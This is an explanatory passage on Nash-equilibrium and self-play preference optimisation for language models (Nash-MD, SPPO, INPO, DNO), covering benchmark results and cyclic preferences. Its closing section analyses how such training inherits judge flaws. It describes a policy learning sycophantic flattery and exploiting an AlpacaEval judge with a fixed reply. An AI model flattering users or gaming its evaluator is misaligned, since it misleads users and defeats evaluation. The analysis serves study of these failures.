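### From the theorem to language models

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to language models in 2023. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle. Each player also pays the usual KL penalty. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, with the same form as the best policy in the derivation of DPO but with a win rate in place of the reward:

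π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(W(y, π*) / α) / Z

The win rate depends on π*, so the formula does not give π* directly. The team's algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches π* by having the current policy play against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy converges, so there is no need to store old versions. After T rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (α²(T + 1)). With α = 0.1, this bound takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. The proof assumes that win rates are exact and that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately.

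The researchers tested several versions on text summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best Nash-MD version won 59.8 per cent of comparisons with a model trained on a learned reward. Plain self-play won 48.9 per cent, and a policy trained only to beat the starting model won 14.8 per cent. They do not claim their method is better, because the reward and preference models may have differed in quality.

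*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO, which approximates the multiplicative-weights update. It estimates each response's win rate by comparing the response with other samples, and can replace the normalising term Z with a constant.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates. In each round of their method, INPO, the current policy π_t writes pairs of responses and a judge picks a winner from each. Training then minimises (h − η/2)², where:

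h = log[π(winner) / π(loser)] − αη log[π_ref(winner) / π_ref(loser)] − (1 − αη) log[π_t(winner) / π_t(loser)]

With α = 0, h is the change in the log-ratio between winner and loser during the round, and the loss function's target for h is η/2. Suppose the policy writes A and B equally often, the judge prefers A 70 per cent of the time, and η is 0.1. The target for the change in A's log-ratio over B is +0.05 when A wins and −0.05 when B wins, so the average is +0.02. The multiplicative-weights update gives the same result, because A and B have win rates of 60 and 40 per cent against the policy, and 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02.

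This equivalence requires both responses to be random draws from the current policy. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead sampled eight responses to each prompt and trained on the best and the worst, which the proof does not cover. They trained a model based on Llama 3 8B for three rounds, using either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a pairwise preference model as the judge. The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval:

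| Method | Training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Repeated DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Repeated DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

With a reward model as the judge, INPO beat repeated DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval. Switching to the preference model added another 5.0 points. A reward model's preferences are never cyclic, so handling cycles can't explain the first gain, which is most of the improvement. The other 5.0 points may just reflect a more accurate judge.

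Three rounds are also too few for the guarantee to mean much. Even with three options, the Hedge limit after three rounds is 93 per cent. INPO's proof replaces ln N with a KL divergence from the starting policy, which helps when the number of possible responses is very large. But the limit for the average policy still shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds.

### Newer methods and results

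In later work, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the latest policy converges without a KL penalty under a modified multiplicative-weights update. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. The even mixture of A, B and C meets this condition, but a language model can write many bad responses that no equilibrium would include. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) adds exploration so that the policy tries responses it would otherwise rarely write. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends INPO from one opponent to several.

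More rounds of training do not always help in practice. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that the MT-Bench score of a Llama 3 model trained with SPPO fell from 8.01 to 7.93, and that a Mistral 7B model dropped below its starting score after one round. S-SPPO adds a calibration step to make training more stable. After three rounds, its Mistral model had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 30.8 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent for SPPO.

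Direct Nash Optimization, another method from 2024, has a convergence proof that relies on exact win rates. Its practical version repeats DPO on pairs with a large gap in ratings. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and point out that the guarantee does not apply to it. In three rounds, the practical version raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8 to 18.4. These results are from single runs in 2024.

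GPT-4o wrote example answers, rated the training responses and judged the final test, so its preferences could account for some of the gain. When open-weight models wrote the examples and rated the responses instead, the gains against GPT-4o were 62 per cent as large for Llama and 82 per cent as large for Mistral. In separate runs, leaving out the example answers lowered the win rate by at least 6 points. Learning from a stronger model therefore contributed to the method's success, along with self-play.

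### How often preferences are cyclic

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three raters are enough. If their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. A consistent rater can hold at most two of these three preferences, so the majorities cannot all exceed two thirds. A cycle with 70 per cent majorities would therefore require some raters to be inconsistent.

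Psychologists have long asked whether individual people have cyclic preferences. Dudík and colleagues, who use web search as their main example, report that problems with no overall winner arise regularly in practice. There is less evidence about responses from language models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cycles from existing ratings by switching the criterion between comparisons, for example from honesty to helpfulness. Such data can be used to test whether a preference model learns a cycle, but they don't show how often raters produce one.

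Language models used as judges do produce cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) cites evidence that GPT-4's comparisons are often cyclic and that trying six prompts helped little. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that many cycles are mistakes and not preferences worth preserving. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes instead that a model may switch between several consistent rankings, so that a cycle appears only when researchers combine its answers.

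Cycles can also arise by chance. If three responses are equally good and a judge picks the winner of each pair at random, two of the eight possible outcomes (25 per cent) are cycles.

The summarisation results in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* show at most a weak cycle. A policy averaged over training beat the reward-trained model, which beat the self-play model, which beat the averaged policy, each winning about 51 per cent of comparisons. These margins are small enough to be noise. The best Nash-MD version beat all 13 other models, so it was not part of any cycle. But these win rates are averages over many prompts and could hide cycles on individual ones.

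### A guarantee relative to the judge

A von Neumann winner is hard to beat only by the judge's standards. If raters prefer flattery to a frank correction 60 per cent of the time, their preferences between the two contain no cycle for self-play to resolve. Without a KL penalty, the von Neumann winner flatters every time, as does a policy that maximises a learned reward. Self-play would not have stopped users' approval of agreeable answers from making GPT-4o sycophantic.

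Win rates limit how much a policy can gain from one mistake in the feedback, because a win rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, whereas a reward model can give an empty apology any score. Suppose a judge always prefers the apology to any other response and is indifferent between the others. In the penalised equilibrium, the apology's odds are exp(0.5/α) times their initial value. If one response in a thousand was initially an apology, the share still rises to 13 per cent with α = 0.1 and to 96 per cent with α = 0.05.

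Such mistakes exist in widely used judges. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program that gave the same specially written reply to every prompt reached a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. With a judge like that and no KL penalty, a policy that answered the questions properly but usually lost to this reply could not be the equilibrium. Perfect self-play would have to learn the reply or find something that the judge rated at least as highly.
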